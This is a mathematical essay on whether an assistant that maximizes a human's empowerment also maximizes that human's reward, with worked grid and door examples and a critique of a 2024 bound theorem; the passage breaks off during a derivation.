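# When maximizing a human's empowerment also maximizes the human's reward

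## Empowerment and reward: the two quantities compared

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general-purpose drive for animals and artificial agents, something worth having more of whatever the task, as money is for a person or social rank for a chimpanzee. Later researchers applied it to helping people. A robot that does not know what a person wants can still act so that the person's own actions have more influence, and let the person decide how to use it. This helps if people with more influence also get more of what they want. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, reward measures how much an agent gets of what it wants. Whether more empowerment brings more reward is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how the two are defined.

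*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) has an example that introduces both quantities. A simulated person stands on a grid with a block on each of their four sides, and the blocks are too heavy for them to move. An assistant can push a block into any open square next to that block. It observes where the blocks and the person are, but not which square the person is trying to reach. It could try to guess that square and clear a path to it, or it could move blocks so that the person can reach more squares, without guessing which ones matter.

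### The shared environment and the human's reward

The grid is a simple case of a shared environment. It has states s (here, the positions of the person and the blocks), human actions a (a step in one of four directions, or standing still), assistant actions b (pushing a block), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b), which give the chance of each next state s′ after both act. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses these elements to define assistance games, in which the human and the assistant share the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) uses the same notation to study empowerment.

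The human and the assistant each have a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. From the human's side, the assistant's policy is part of the environment. After averaging over the assistant's possible actions, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the human's action. The assistant can therefore change how much the human's actions achieve without doing anything to the human.

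What the human wants enters through a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state, for instance 1 to the square the person wants and 0 to all others. The assistant does not know R. It has at most a goal prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions the human might have. Myers and colleagues offer several readings of this distribution: uncertainty about one person's objective, a set of skills one person may try out, or a population of people who want different things. Human reward, J, is the average over the goal prior of the discounted reward that the human can expect with the assistant present:

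J = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The average also covers starting states and randomness in the environment and in both policies. J depends on how soon the person collects reward as well as on whether they collect it. With γ = 0.9, a person who collects a single reward of 1 after three steps scores 0.9³, or about 0.73. If they first have to wait two steps for a block to move, they score 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

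J also depends on how competently the human acts. Most of the theory assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better actions more often but not always:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here π is the human's policy, and Q(s, a) is the action value, the discounted reward the human can expect after taking action a in state s. The human chooses uniformly at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect rationality as β grows without limit (*Human irrationality*, 2021). If two actions have values 1 and 0, the human picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

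This formula, the Boltzmann distribution, has a principled justification. Many distributions over choices keep the human's average reward within a given distance of the best available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the Boltzmann distribution is the most random of these, and so makes the fewest extra assumptions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. However, it models noise, and people also err systematically. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that recovering people's values from their behaviour takes richer models.

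### Mutual information, with doors

Empowerment rests on mutual information: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. The mutual information between the human's action A and the next state S′ is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

that is, the uncertainty about the outcome, less the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads the formula as a combination of variety and control. The outcomes have to differ, and the actions have to determine them.

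Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors in front of a person. Door A is too small for the person. Doors B and C lead to different places, and door D leads to the same place as C. If only B and C are open and the person takes each half the time, the destination is uncertain by 1 bit. Knowing the door removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If only C and D are open, the person still chooses freely between two doors, but the destination is certain beforehand, so the mutual information is 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

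Unreliable doors fall in between. If B and C each lead to the intended place 90% of the time and to the other place 10% of the time, the destination is still uncertain by 1 bit at the start, but 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the person chooses a door, so the choice carries 0.53 bits of information about the destination.

If B, C and D are all open and reliable, and the person chooses among them evenly, B leads to one destination a third of the time, and C and D lead to the other two thirds of the time. The mutual information drops to 0.92 bits, although the person has one more door than before. Taking B half the time would restore the full bit, because the person would then reach both destinations equally often. Mutual information thus depends on how often the person takes each action as well as on the environment, and there are two ways to deal with its dependence on action frequency.

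### Potential and effective empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues removed the dependence by taking the best case. Potential empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve from a state s:

potential empowerment(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, and Sₙ is the state at the end of the sequence. The 2005 definition replaces Sₙ with what the agent's sensors register at that point, which is equivalent if the agent observes the full state. This maximum is a channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry. The capacity is zero if the agent's actions don't affect what it perceives. Actions with identical effects count as one, so having door D as well as door C does not increase the capacity.

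*Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a deterministic world, potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The boxed-in person has five actions that all end on the same square, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the assistant pushes one block a square further away, the person can reach two squares in one step, which gives 1 bit. With all four sides clear, the person can reach five squares, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Empowerment also depends on the horizon. After the single push, the person can reach four squares in two steps, which gives 2 bits.

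Myers and colleagues kept the dependence instead. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the human's actions and future states under the way the human and the assistant actually behave, added up over time:

effective empowerment = E[ I(A₀; S⁺ | s₀) + γ I(A₁; S⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(A₂; S⁺ | s₂) + … ]

S⁺ is the state a random number of steps after the action, with each additional step less likely by a factor of γ. The formula contains no maximum, and one practical reason is that a learning assistant has records of what the person does but not of what a more capable person might have done. At any given state, the information that actual behaviour produces cannot exceed the capacity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) explains this for the one-step case.

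The blocks example shows how much empowerment and reward can differ. Suppose the person is equally likely to want the square to the east and push that way, or to want to stay and stand still. The horizon is one step, and the reward is 1 if the person is on the square they want after that step.

| Blocks the assistant removes | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
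| none | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| west | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| east | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| all four | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 1 |

Removing the western block gives the person an option they never use, which counts toward potential empowerment but not effective empowerment. Removing all four blocks instead of only the eastern one more than doubles potential empowerment but leaves the person equally well off.

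Effective empowerment follows reward in this table, but it would not if every person in the goal prior wanted the eastern square. Every person would then push east, the action would carry no information, and effective empowerment would be zero in all four rows, although each person would get what they wanted once the eastern block was gone. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that, once the goal is given, someone who pursues it without any randomness generates no information through their actions. Effective empowerment needs variation in what people do, which can come from noise as well as from differing goals. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between pushing east and standing still, wanting neither, would produce the same 1 bit.

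An agent that maximizes its own empowerment also behaves differently depending on which of the two quantities it uses. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks potential empowerment walks to the top and stays there, because all the trails start from the top, while one that seeks effective empowerment goes down a different trail each time.

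The formula for potential empowerment does not include the human's goals. Goals affect effective empowerment only through the human's actions, and its formula does not measure whether the human reaches their goal. Any link between either quantity and J must therefore come from assumptions about the environment, the goal prior and the human.

### The conjecture that empowerment serves many goals

Salge and colleagues open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, which they take as a sign that people value being prepared. Their AI Empowerment Hypothesis extends this idea to machines: empowerment provides a motive that depends on no particular task yet produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. They present this as a hypothesis and ask when maximizing empowerment helps with a task that someone specifies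 only later.

Their main evidence came from mazes. In a ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues had studied, potential empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits, for a square with 11 squares within reach, to 5.52 bits, for a square with 46. Squares with high empowerment also tend to have a short average distance to all other squares in the maze, so an agent that doesn't yet know its goal would do well to wait on one. But this pattern depends on the maze having a similar structure throughout. In a variant with a box that the agent can push, the pattern breaks down when the box is beyond the agent's horizon, and Salge and colleagues knew of no general account of when it holds. Ji and colleagues proved a version for finite environments in 2026 and describe it as a partial answer.

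Salge and colleagues also named an exception. An agent that maximizes empowerment will not go to the state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered. An agent acting for itself can easily avoid this problem by switching from maximizing empowerment to doing a task once it has one. This is harder for an assistant, because the person may have had a goal all along, and the assistant keeps maximizing the person's empowerment while the person tries to reach it. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and will have fewer places to go on holiday as a result. An assistant that protected the family's options would be working against them. The conjecture concerns an agent's own empowerment, and evidence from lone agents in mazes applies to assistance only where the person's goals do not reduce their options in this way.

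### A bound, a ranking and a coincidence of optima

"Empowerment is good for reward" can mean at least three things. Let E be a person's empowerment, potential or effective, and J their reward, both under a given assistant policy.

A bound means that J is at least f(E) for every assistant policy, where f is an increasing function, so high empowerment guarantees some reward. The function f is needed because E is measured in bits and J in units of reward. A ranking means that if one assistant policy gives the person higher E than another, it also gives higher J. A coincidence of optima means only that the same assistant policy maximizes both E and J. E and J may still order the other policies differently.

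If policies with more empowerment always have more reward, then a policy that has the highest empowerment on its own also has the highest reward. A lower bound on reward in terms of empowerment guarantees neither the same ranking nor the same best policy. To illustrate, we can assign invented numbers to three assistant policies and assume that theory guarantees J ≥ E/4, where J is reward and E is empowerment.

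| Assistant policy | Empowerment E | Guaranteed reward E/4 | Actual reward J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The bound holds in every row, but ranking the policies by empowerment reverses their ranking by reward. An assistant that learns to raise empowerment moves from A to B to C. The guaranteed minimum reward triples from A to C, while the person's actual reward falls at each step. The bound is still useful because, if reward cannot exceed 1, whoever adopts C knows that no other policy could have done better by more than 0.25. But that protection depends on the guaranteed minimum being high, and a minimum of 0.05 would satisfy the same kind of theorem and protect almost nobody.

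If only C's reward changes, to 0.97, C becomes best on both empowerment and reward, so the optima coincide. But A still has higher reward than B and lower empowerment. Training seldom reaches the optimum, and a run that moves from A to B and stalls there leaves the person worse off than if it had stayed at A. For an assistant that improves step by step, we would therefore want empowerment and reward to rank all the options the same way, which is also the hardest property to prove. The 2024 theorem by Myers and colleagues, the first to formally link empowerment with reward, states a bound rather than a shared ranking.

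Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured how far a valid bound can fall short of giving a ranking. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the human has eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any of the five outcomes may be the goal, and the human takes the action most likely to bring it about. In their theory, potential empowerment is at least as large as goal revelation, the mutual information between the human's goal and the observed course of events. Goal revelation in turn has a lower bound, which they calculate from goal attainment, the probability that the human reaches a goal when pursuing it. Both inequalities held in all 50,000 states.

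The rankings agreed only in part. The state with the most potential empowerment was also the state with the most goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and the state with the most goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. The authors compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, since a random pick among 50 states would match 2% of the time. In this set-up, the floor puts the states in the same order as the human's average goal attainment, which is J for a human who looks one step ahead and has a uniform goal prior. The rank correlation between potential empowerment and the floor was 0.58 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. So in about four out of five pairs of states, the human does better in the state with more potential empowerment. The order is wrong in the remaining fifth, even though these environments favour agreement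 by making every outcome a possible goal and giving the human no influence over anything irrelevant.

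## A single choice: where the two agree exactly and what breaks the agreement

In the simplest case of assistance, empowerment and reward agree completely. An assistant sets up a situation, and then the human makes one choice and reaches one of N outcomes. One outcome is the human's goal, but the assistant does not know which, and its goal prior gives each a probability of 1/N. The human gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so human reward, J, is the average probability of reaching the goal. Information is in bits throughout this section, and C is potential empowerment, the channel capacity.

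### Without noise

Suppose that each action leads to one outcome for certain and that the human can reach k of the N outcomes. The human succeeds whenever the goal is one of those k, so J = k/N. Potential empowerment is log₂ k, because the world is deterministic. Together these give

J = 2^C / N

Both quantities rise with k and depend on nothing else about the set-up, so they rank all set-ups identically. In the example of the person boxed in by four blocks, suppose that the person is equally likely to want any of the five squares they could ever reach in one step, including the one they stand on:

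| Sides the assistant clears | Reachable squares | Potential empowerment | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 1 |

Each cleared side adds the same 0.2 to the reward but adds fewer bits of empowerment than the last. This matters if the assistant is unsure what its action will do. Suppose it can either clear one side for certain, which leaves the person with two reachable squares, or take a gamble that leaves them with one or four, with equal probability. Average empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, so an assistant that maximizes the average is indifferent. The person is better off with the gamble, which has an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

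Effective empowerment also depends on what the person does when they cannot reach their goal. If they can reach two of the five squares and pick between them at random whenever the goal is out of reach, effective empowerment is 1 bit. If they always stand still instead, they stand still four times out of five, and effective empowerment is 0.72 bits. Effective empowerment still rises with every extra square the person can reach, as long as their fallback stays the same.

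### With noise, empowerment gives a lower bound

Now let the actions be unreliable, and write P(g | a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome g. A human who always picks the best action for their goal reaches goal g with probability maxₐ P(g | a). Averaging over the N equally likely goals gives

J = (1/N) Σ_g maxₐ P(g | a)

The sum on the right, which equals NJ, is the number of fully reliable outcomes that would earn the same reward. Potential empowerment can never exceed the logarithm of this number. To prove it, take any probabilities p(a) with which the human might choose actions, and let P(g) = Σₐ p(a) P(g | a) be the resulting probability of each outcome. The mutual information between action and outcome is an average of logarithms:

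I = Σ p(a) P(g | a) log₂ [P(g | a) / P(g)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions and outcomes that can occur. The logarithm curves downward, so by Jensen's inequality an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

I ≤ log₂ Σ p(a) P(g | a) · P(g | a) / P(g)

Replacing the second P(g | a) with the largest value that any action achieves for that outcome cannot make the sum smaller. The remaining factors, p(a) P(g | a) / P(g), add up to 1 over the actions for each outcome, which leaves

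I ≤ log₂ Σ_g maxₐ P(g | a) = log₂(NJ)

This holds for every way of choosing actions, including the one that maximizes the mutual information. Therefore C ≤ log₂(NJ), or

J ≥ 2^C / N

The two sides are equal when there is no noise, and also when the human's actions make no difference, in which case C = 0 and J = 1/N. In between, the bound can be loose. For example, if there are two doors and each leads to the intended place 90% of the time, C is 0.53 bits and the bound guarantees a reward of at least 0.72, while the actual reward is 0.9.

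Privacy researchers call log₂(NJ) maximal leakage. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) studied an eavesdropper who sees a signal, such as the timing of someone's keystrokes, and tries to guess a secret that influenced it. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the signal can multiply the chance of a correct guess. They proved that it equals the logarithm of the sum above, with the secret input replacing the action and the signal replacing the outcome.

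Issa and colleagues also showed that maximal leakage can exceed mutual information by any factor, using a noisy two-way channel just like the pair of doors. If each door leads to the intended place only 55% of the time, log₂(NJ) is 0.14 bits and C is 0.007 bits, about a nineteenth as much. Near an even chance, reward rises in proportion to the person's influence over the outcome, whereas capacity rises with the square of that influence. Issa and colleagues explain that capacity counts only the messages a receiver can reconstruct reliably, while a guesser benefits from any improvement in the odds. A person making a single choice is like the guesser, because a 55% chance of success is worth 0.55 however unreliable it is.

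### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, arrived at nearly the same sum from a different direction. They objected that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals, and they wanted an objective for AI systems that does. Their measure, individual power, adds up goal attainment, discounted for delay and raised to an exponent ζ, over all the goals the human might have:

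individual power = log₂ Σ_g (goal attainment of g)^ζ

An earlier version appeared in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which describes it as effectively counting the goals a human can achieve. If the human can reach k goals with certainty, individual power is log₂ k for any exponent ζ.

Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 3 states that, for a single choice, individual power is at least as large as potential empowerment. It assumes that each outcome is a separate goal, that the human always picks the best action and that ζ = 1. If we leave out the discount, as their proof does, individual power is then exactly log₂(NJ), so the proposition restates the bound above. With the discount, the inequality can fail. For example, with two outcomes that the human can each bring about with certainty and γ = 0.9, individual power would be 0.85 bits, while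 potential empowerment would be 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham note that the inequality also fails for a human who makes mistakes.

With ζ = 1, individual power would therefore rank set-ups exactly as reward does. But Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms that require ζ to be greater than 1. Under one axiom, discounting all goals alike must not change how situations rank, which restricts the formula to powers of goal attainment. Another axiom, a preference for reliability, requires power to increase when some attainment shifts from a harder goal to an easier one. Among the possible exponents, only those above 1 satisfy it. Suppose a person can reach one goal with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.6, and a change makes these 0.3 and 0.7. With ζ = 1, the sum is 1 before and after, which violates the reliability axiom. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squared probabilities rises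 from 0.52 to 0.58.

The argument for the reliability axiom is that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. Suppose there are four rooms. In the first case, the person can choose between two of the rooms and is certain to get the one they choose. In the second, they can choose between a coin toss for rooms 1 and 2 and a coin toss for rooms 3 and 4. Human reward is 0.5 and potential empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, but individual power with ζ = 2 is 1 bit in the first case and 0 bits in the second. The axiom therefore adds a value judgement that neither human reward nor potential empowerment contains.

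Heitzig and Potham's argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 rests on the same judgement. If one of k outcomes happens for certain whatever the human does, individual power is 0. If chance picks among the k outcomes with equal probability, individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is negative. They regard the random case as the opposite of one where the human can bring about any of the k outcomes and has power log₂ k. Setting ζ = 2 makes the two values equal in size and opposite in sign. But a person who is equally likely to want each outcome gets what they want with probability 1/k whether the outcome is fixed or random. Someone who cares only about the average therefore needs a reason from outside J to choose ζ = 2.

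### Two reliable outcomes or four unreliable ones

Noise alone can make empowerment and reward rank set-ups differently. Suppose there are N = 4 rooms, and the assistant can offer the person one of two sets of doors. One set gives reliable access to two rooms. The other has a door for each of the four rooms, but each door leads to the right room with probability 0.6 and to each of the other three with probability 0.4/3 (about 0.13).

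With the reliable doors, C = log₂ 2 = 1 bit and J = 2/4 = 0.5. With the unreliable ones, the person does best for empowerment by using all four doors equally often, which makes every room equally likely and the uncertainty about the outcome 2 bits. The uncertainty that remains once we know the door is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂(0.4/3) = 0.44 + 1.16 = 1.60 bits

so C = 2 − 1.60 = 0.40 bits. The person reaches the room they want with probability 0.6, whichever it is.

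| Set-up | Potential empowerment | Guaranteed reward 2^C/N | Human reward | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two reliable rooms | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| four rooms at 60% | 0.40 bits | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1.26 bits | 0.53 bits |

The bound holds in both rows, but an assistant that maximizes potential empowerment chooses the reliable doors, which lowers the person's average success rate by 0.1. Maximizing effective empowerment leads to the same choice, because it is 0.40 bits for the unreliable doors and between 0.81 and 1 bit for the reliable ones, depending on which door the person takes when neither leads to the goal. Maximizing individual power also leads to the reliable doors if ζ is above about 1.36, as it is at Heitzig and Potham's recommended value of 2.

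When each of the four doors works between 50% and about 81% of the time, the person is better off with four doors, but potential empowerment does not favour them. This disagreement gets worse as the number of outcomes grows. With 1,024 rooms and a door for each that works half the time, C is just over 4 bits and J is 0.5. Reliable access to only 17 rooms gives 4.09 bits, so an empowerment-maximizing assistant would choose it, and the person's chance of reaching their goal would drop from 50% to 1.7%.

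Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured how much noise matters in less contrived cases. Their random environments have the structure described in this section, so only noise can separate empowerment from reward there, and the rank correlation of 0.58 between the two reflects its effect. On average, log₂(NJ) was 1.23 bits and potential empowerment was 0.59 bits, so actual reward was typically about one and a half times the guaranteed minimum.

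They also varied the amount of noise and the number of options, and measured how closely goal revelation agreed in rank with potential empowerment and with the minimum they derive from goal attainment, which orders states by J here. When actions had more predictable outcomes, the correlation between goal revelation and potential empowerment rose from 0.754 to 0.809, and the correlation between goal revelation and the minimum rose from 0.617 to 0.715. Both correlations fell when there were more outcomes and actions, as expected from the example with 1,024 rooms.

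### When some goals are likelier than others

An uneven goal prior causes disagreement even if every action is reliable. Suppose the assistant can unlock one of two doors. One door leads to three rooms, each of which the person wants with probability 0.05. The other leads to a single room, which the person wants with probability 0.85. The person can enter any room behind the unlocked door.

| Door the assistant unlocks | Potential empowerment | Human reward |
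|---|---|---|
| the door to three rooms | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 |
| the door to one room | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | 0.85 |

Maximizing potential empowerment leaves the person with less than a fifth of the reward they could have had. Effective empowerment makes the same mistake, since it is at least 0.57 bits behind the first door and 0 behind the second. Even the lower bound fails, because 2^1.58/4 is 0.75 and the person gets 0.15. What survives is a weaker bound, in which the probability of the least likely goal replaces 1/N:

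J ≥ p_min × 2^C

In the example this gives 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which the three-room door matches exactly. If the prior includes a goal that almost nobody has, the bound guarantees almost nothing.

If there is no noise and the assistant could make any set of outcomes reachable, the two rankings conflict only when the prior is uneven enough. More empowerment then means more reachable outcomes, and this never reduces reward as long as, for every k, the k + 1 least likely goals have at least as much total probability as the k most likely ones. With four outcomes, the two least likely goals must together be at least as likely as the most likely one. Here, the two least likely goals have a total probability of 0.10, and the most likely has 0.85. The condition allows less unevenness as the number of outcomes grows. If half of 100 outcomes are more likely than average and the other half are less likely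 by the same amount, each can differ from the average by at most about 1%. Even when the condition holds, sets of the same size have equal empowerment but may have different rewards, so only a uniform prior makes the two rankings identical.

Whether a prior is uniform depends partly on how we count outcomes. Suppose the popular room contains 17 seats, the person can pick any of them, and they want each with probability 0.05. There are now 20 equally likely goals. Unlocking the popular room gives log₂ 17, or 4.09, bits of empowerment and a reward of 0.85, so the conflict disappears. But if the person doesn't care where they sit, counting the seats separately adds empowerment without adding anything they value. Heitzig and Potham raise a similar worry about individual power, which someone could distort by dividing some goals into many more variants than others.

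They also suggest fixing this by replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by a prior that the assistant updates as it learns about the person. In a single choice with ζ = 1, individual power would then equal log₂ J, and its ranking would be correct for any prior. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* likewise says its argument would need a correction favouring likelier states if the prior were not uniform. Either way, the assistant needs some estimate of what people want, which empowerment-based assistance was supposed to do without.

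### Exact conditions for agreement

For equally likely goals, noise does not always break the equality J = 2^C/N. Issa and colleagues give the exact conditions under which mutual information equals maximal leakage. Applied to potential empowerment, they require some mix of actions with two properties:

- Every action in the mix that can lead to an outcome does so with the same probability, and no action outside the mix does better.
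- For every reachable outcome, the actions that can lead to it make up the same share of the mix.

Reliable actions always allow such a mix. So do three doors to three rooms, where each door leads to one of two rooms on a coin toss and no two doors share the same pair. In that case, C is 0.58 bits and J is 0.5, exactly the guaranteed minimum. The four 60% doors break the first condition because a person aiming for one room can also end up in another, with a lower probability. If every set-up the assistant can choose meets both conditions, and every outcome is equally likely to be the goal, empowerment and reward rank the set-ups in the same order.

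C and J can rank the assistant's choices the same way without equality. If the assistant can only change how accurate the four doors are, with misses always spread evenly over the other rooms, both C and J rise with accuracy from 25% upward. They agree on which accuracy is best, even though J exceeds its minimum at every level between 25% and 100%. The conflict arises when the assistant can trade accuracy against the number of options.

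If the assistant only adds actions and leaves the existing ones unchanged, neither potential empowerment nor the reward of a human who always chooses best can fall, because the human can ignore the new actions. This holds under any amount of noise and any goal prior. One may still rise while the other stays the same. For example, opening a room that nobody wants can raise potential empowerment without raising reward.

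## The 2024 theorem that empowerment bounds reward, and whether its proof holds

In a single choice, potential empowerment puts a floor under reward, and the proof takes a few lines. Most assistance goes on for many steps, with a person who makes mistakes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has a theorem for this harder case. According to its Theorem 3.1, for any β above 0 and for γ close enough to 1,

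√E ≤ (β/e) J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is human reward, β is the human's rationality and e is about 2.718. Information is in nats throughout this section, so an even choice between two options carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The inequality rearranges to J ≥ (e/β)√E. If it were true, an assistant that raised a person's effective empowerment would also raise a guaranteed minimum on their reward, without knowing what they wanted.

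The theorem is false as stated. An example in which a person chooses between two doors satisfies its assumptions but violates its conclusion. Two of the three lemmas used to prove the theorem also fail when we redo the arithmetic.

### The assumptions and a slip in the reward scale

The theorem assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, whose action values Q cover all future reward. It also assumes a uniform prior over the human's possible goals, where each goal is a way of dividing one unit of value among the n states of the environment. The set of all such divisions is called the simplex. The prior favours no state in advance, and a typical person values every state somewhat, for example 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a world of three states.

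The last assumption, which Myers and colleagues call ergodicity, is that some pair of policies gives every state in the environment a positive chance of being the future state S⁺. An environment that occasionally resets to a random state meets this condition automatically.

The formula for the prior has a scaling problem. As printed, it makes (R + 1/n)/(1 − γ) uniform over the simplex. If D is a random point on the simplex, then

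R = (1 − γ)D − 1/n

The printed formula contradicts Myers and colleagues' statements that this prior has zero mean and that J lies between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts 1/n at every step, which adds up to 1/(n(1 − γ)) over a long horizon. With ten states and γ = 0.99, J lies between −10 and −9. J would be negative for every γ above 1 − 1/n, and a square root cannot be less than a negative number, so the theorem would fail for all such γ, whatever anyone did.

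This is presumably a typo. Setting R = (1 − γ)D puts J between 0 and 1, and a person who acts at random gets 1/n on average. Setting R = (1 − γ)(D − 1/n) gives the zero mean but lowers J by 1/n, which makes the inequality harder to satisfy. The calculations below use R = (1 − γ)D, the reading that favours the theorem.

### How the proof is supposed to work

The proof links empowerment to reward through a third quantity, I(R; A), the information that the human's actions carry about their reward function.

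Lemma B.1 compares this with empowerment. It states that over a long enough horizon, the human's actions carry no more information about the future state than about the reward function:

I(A; S⁺) ≤ I(A; R)

As γ approaches 1, S⁺ moves further into the future. Myers and colleagues argue that its distribution then converges to one that does not depend on the current state or the next few actions. It still depends on the reward function, which determines how the human behaves in the long run. They therefore write the dependencies as a chain, A → R → S⁺, and apply the data processing inequality. By this standard result, if X is linked to Z only through Y, then X carries no more information about Z than about Y.

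Lemma B.2 is about how predictable a Boltzmann-rational choice can be. If there are k options with values between 0 and 1, the entropy H of the choice satisfies

H ≥ ln k − (β/e)²

A person with a low β is close to choosing at random, so their entropy is close to the maximum, ln k.

Lemma B.3 uses this to connect information about the reward function with reward:

I(R; A) ≤ ((β/e) E[Q])²

The information equals the entropy of the actions minus the entropy that remains once R is known. The first term is at most the logarithm of the number of options, and Lemma B.2 gives a lower bound on the second. The theorem then follows by summing the information over time, applying Lemmas B.1 and B.3, and replacing the expected action value with J.

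### Lemma B.2 is true

The published proof of Lemma B.2 assumes that the worst case is one option with value 1 and all the others with value 0, but other cases can be worse. With 100 options and β = 1, a single option with value 1 lowers the entropy by 0.010 nats, while 50 such options lower it by 0.111 nats.

A different argument rescues the lemma. Start with a person who has β = 0 and chooses uniformly, so that their entropy is ln k, and raise their rationality gradually to β. When it has reached some level t, entropy falls at the rate t × Var(Q), where the variance is taken over the options as the person currently chooses them. Numbers between 0 and 1 never have a variance above 1/4. The total loss of entropy is therefore at most the integral of t/4 from 0 to β, which gives

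ln k − H ≤ β²/8

This is slightly stronger than what Myers and colleagues needed, since 1/8 is 0.125 and 1/e² is about 0.135. It holds for any number of options and any values between 0 and 1.

### Lemma B.3 puts the ceiling too low

Lemma B.2 states that the information about the reward function is at most (β/e)² nats. To introduce reward, the proof of Lemma B.3 multiplies this upper bound by the square of the human's gain over random action, then replaces the gain with the full expected value. The only justification is that action values are at most 1. But multiplying the bound by a number below 1 makes it smaller, and Lemma B.2 doesn't imply that the information stays within the smaller bound.

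In fact it does not. Suppose a person has two actions, one worth 1 to them and the other worth 0, and that each action is equally likely to be the good one. With β = 1 they choose correctly 73.1% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the goal finds both actions equally likely, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. Once the observer knows the goal, 0.582 nats remain. The action therefore carries 0.111 nats of information about the goal, while the lemma allows

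(0.731/e)² = 0.072 nats

The intermediate step, which uses the gain of 0.231 over random choice, allows only 0.007.

This person values only one outcome, which is not typical of the theorem's prior, but the lemma fails under that prior too. Suppose a person chooses once among ten actions that lead to ten different outcomes, with values drawn uniformly from the simplex. At β = 1 the action carries about 0.0045 nats of information about the reward function, which exceeds the ceiling of about 0.0016 nats.

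If the values of the actions differ by at most c, the variance argument gives a correctly scaled ceiling, I(R; A) ≤ (βc)²/8. This ceiling depends on the gap in value between the best and worst actions, which measures how much the choice matters rather than what the person ends up getting.

Extending the lemma from single actions to sequences creates two further problems. First, there are |A|^(K + 1) possible sequences of K + 1 actions, where |A| is the number of actions, but the lemma uses K|A|. With two actions and K = 3, there are 16 sequences, not 6, so ln(K|A|) is not an upper limit on the entropy. Second, Lemma B.2 covers a person who makes one Boltzmann-rational choice among all the sequences, whereas the theorem's human chooses again at each step, after seeing what has happened. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) avoids the second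 problem in its restatement of the theorem by assuming that the agent picks whole sequences in this way.

### A linear bound that does hold

A bound without the square is easy to prove for a single choice. Let p be the human's choice probabilities for a given reward function and u the uniform distribution over the k actions. The loss of entropy, ln k − H, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to u, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and for a Boltzmann-rational human the two versions have a simple sum:

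KL(p, u) + KL(u, p) = β × (expected value under p − expected value under u)

Neither divergence can be negative, so each is at most the right-hand side. Averaging over reward functions gives

I(R; A) ≤ β × (expected value gained over random action)

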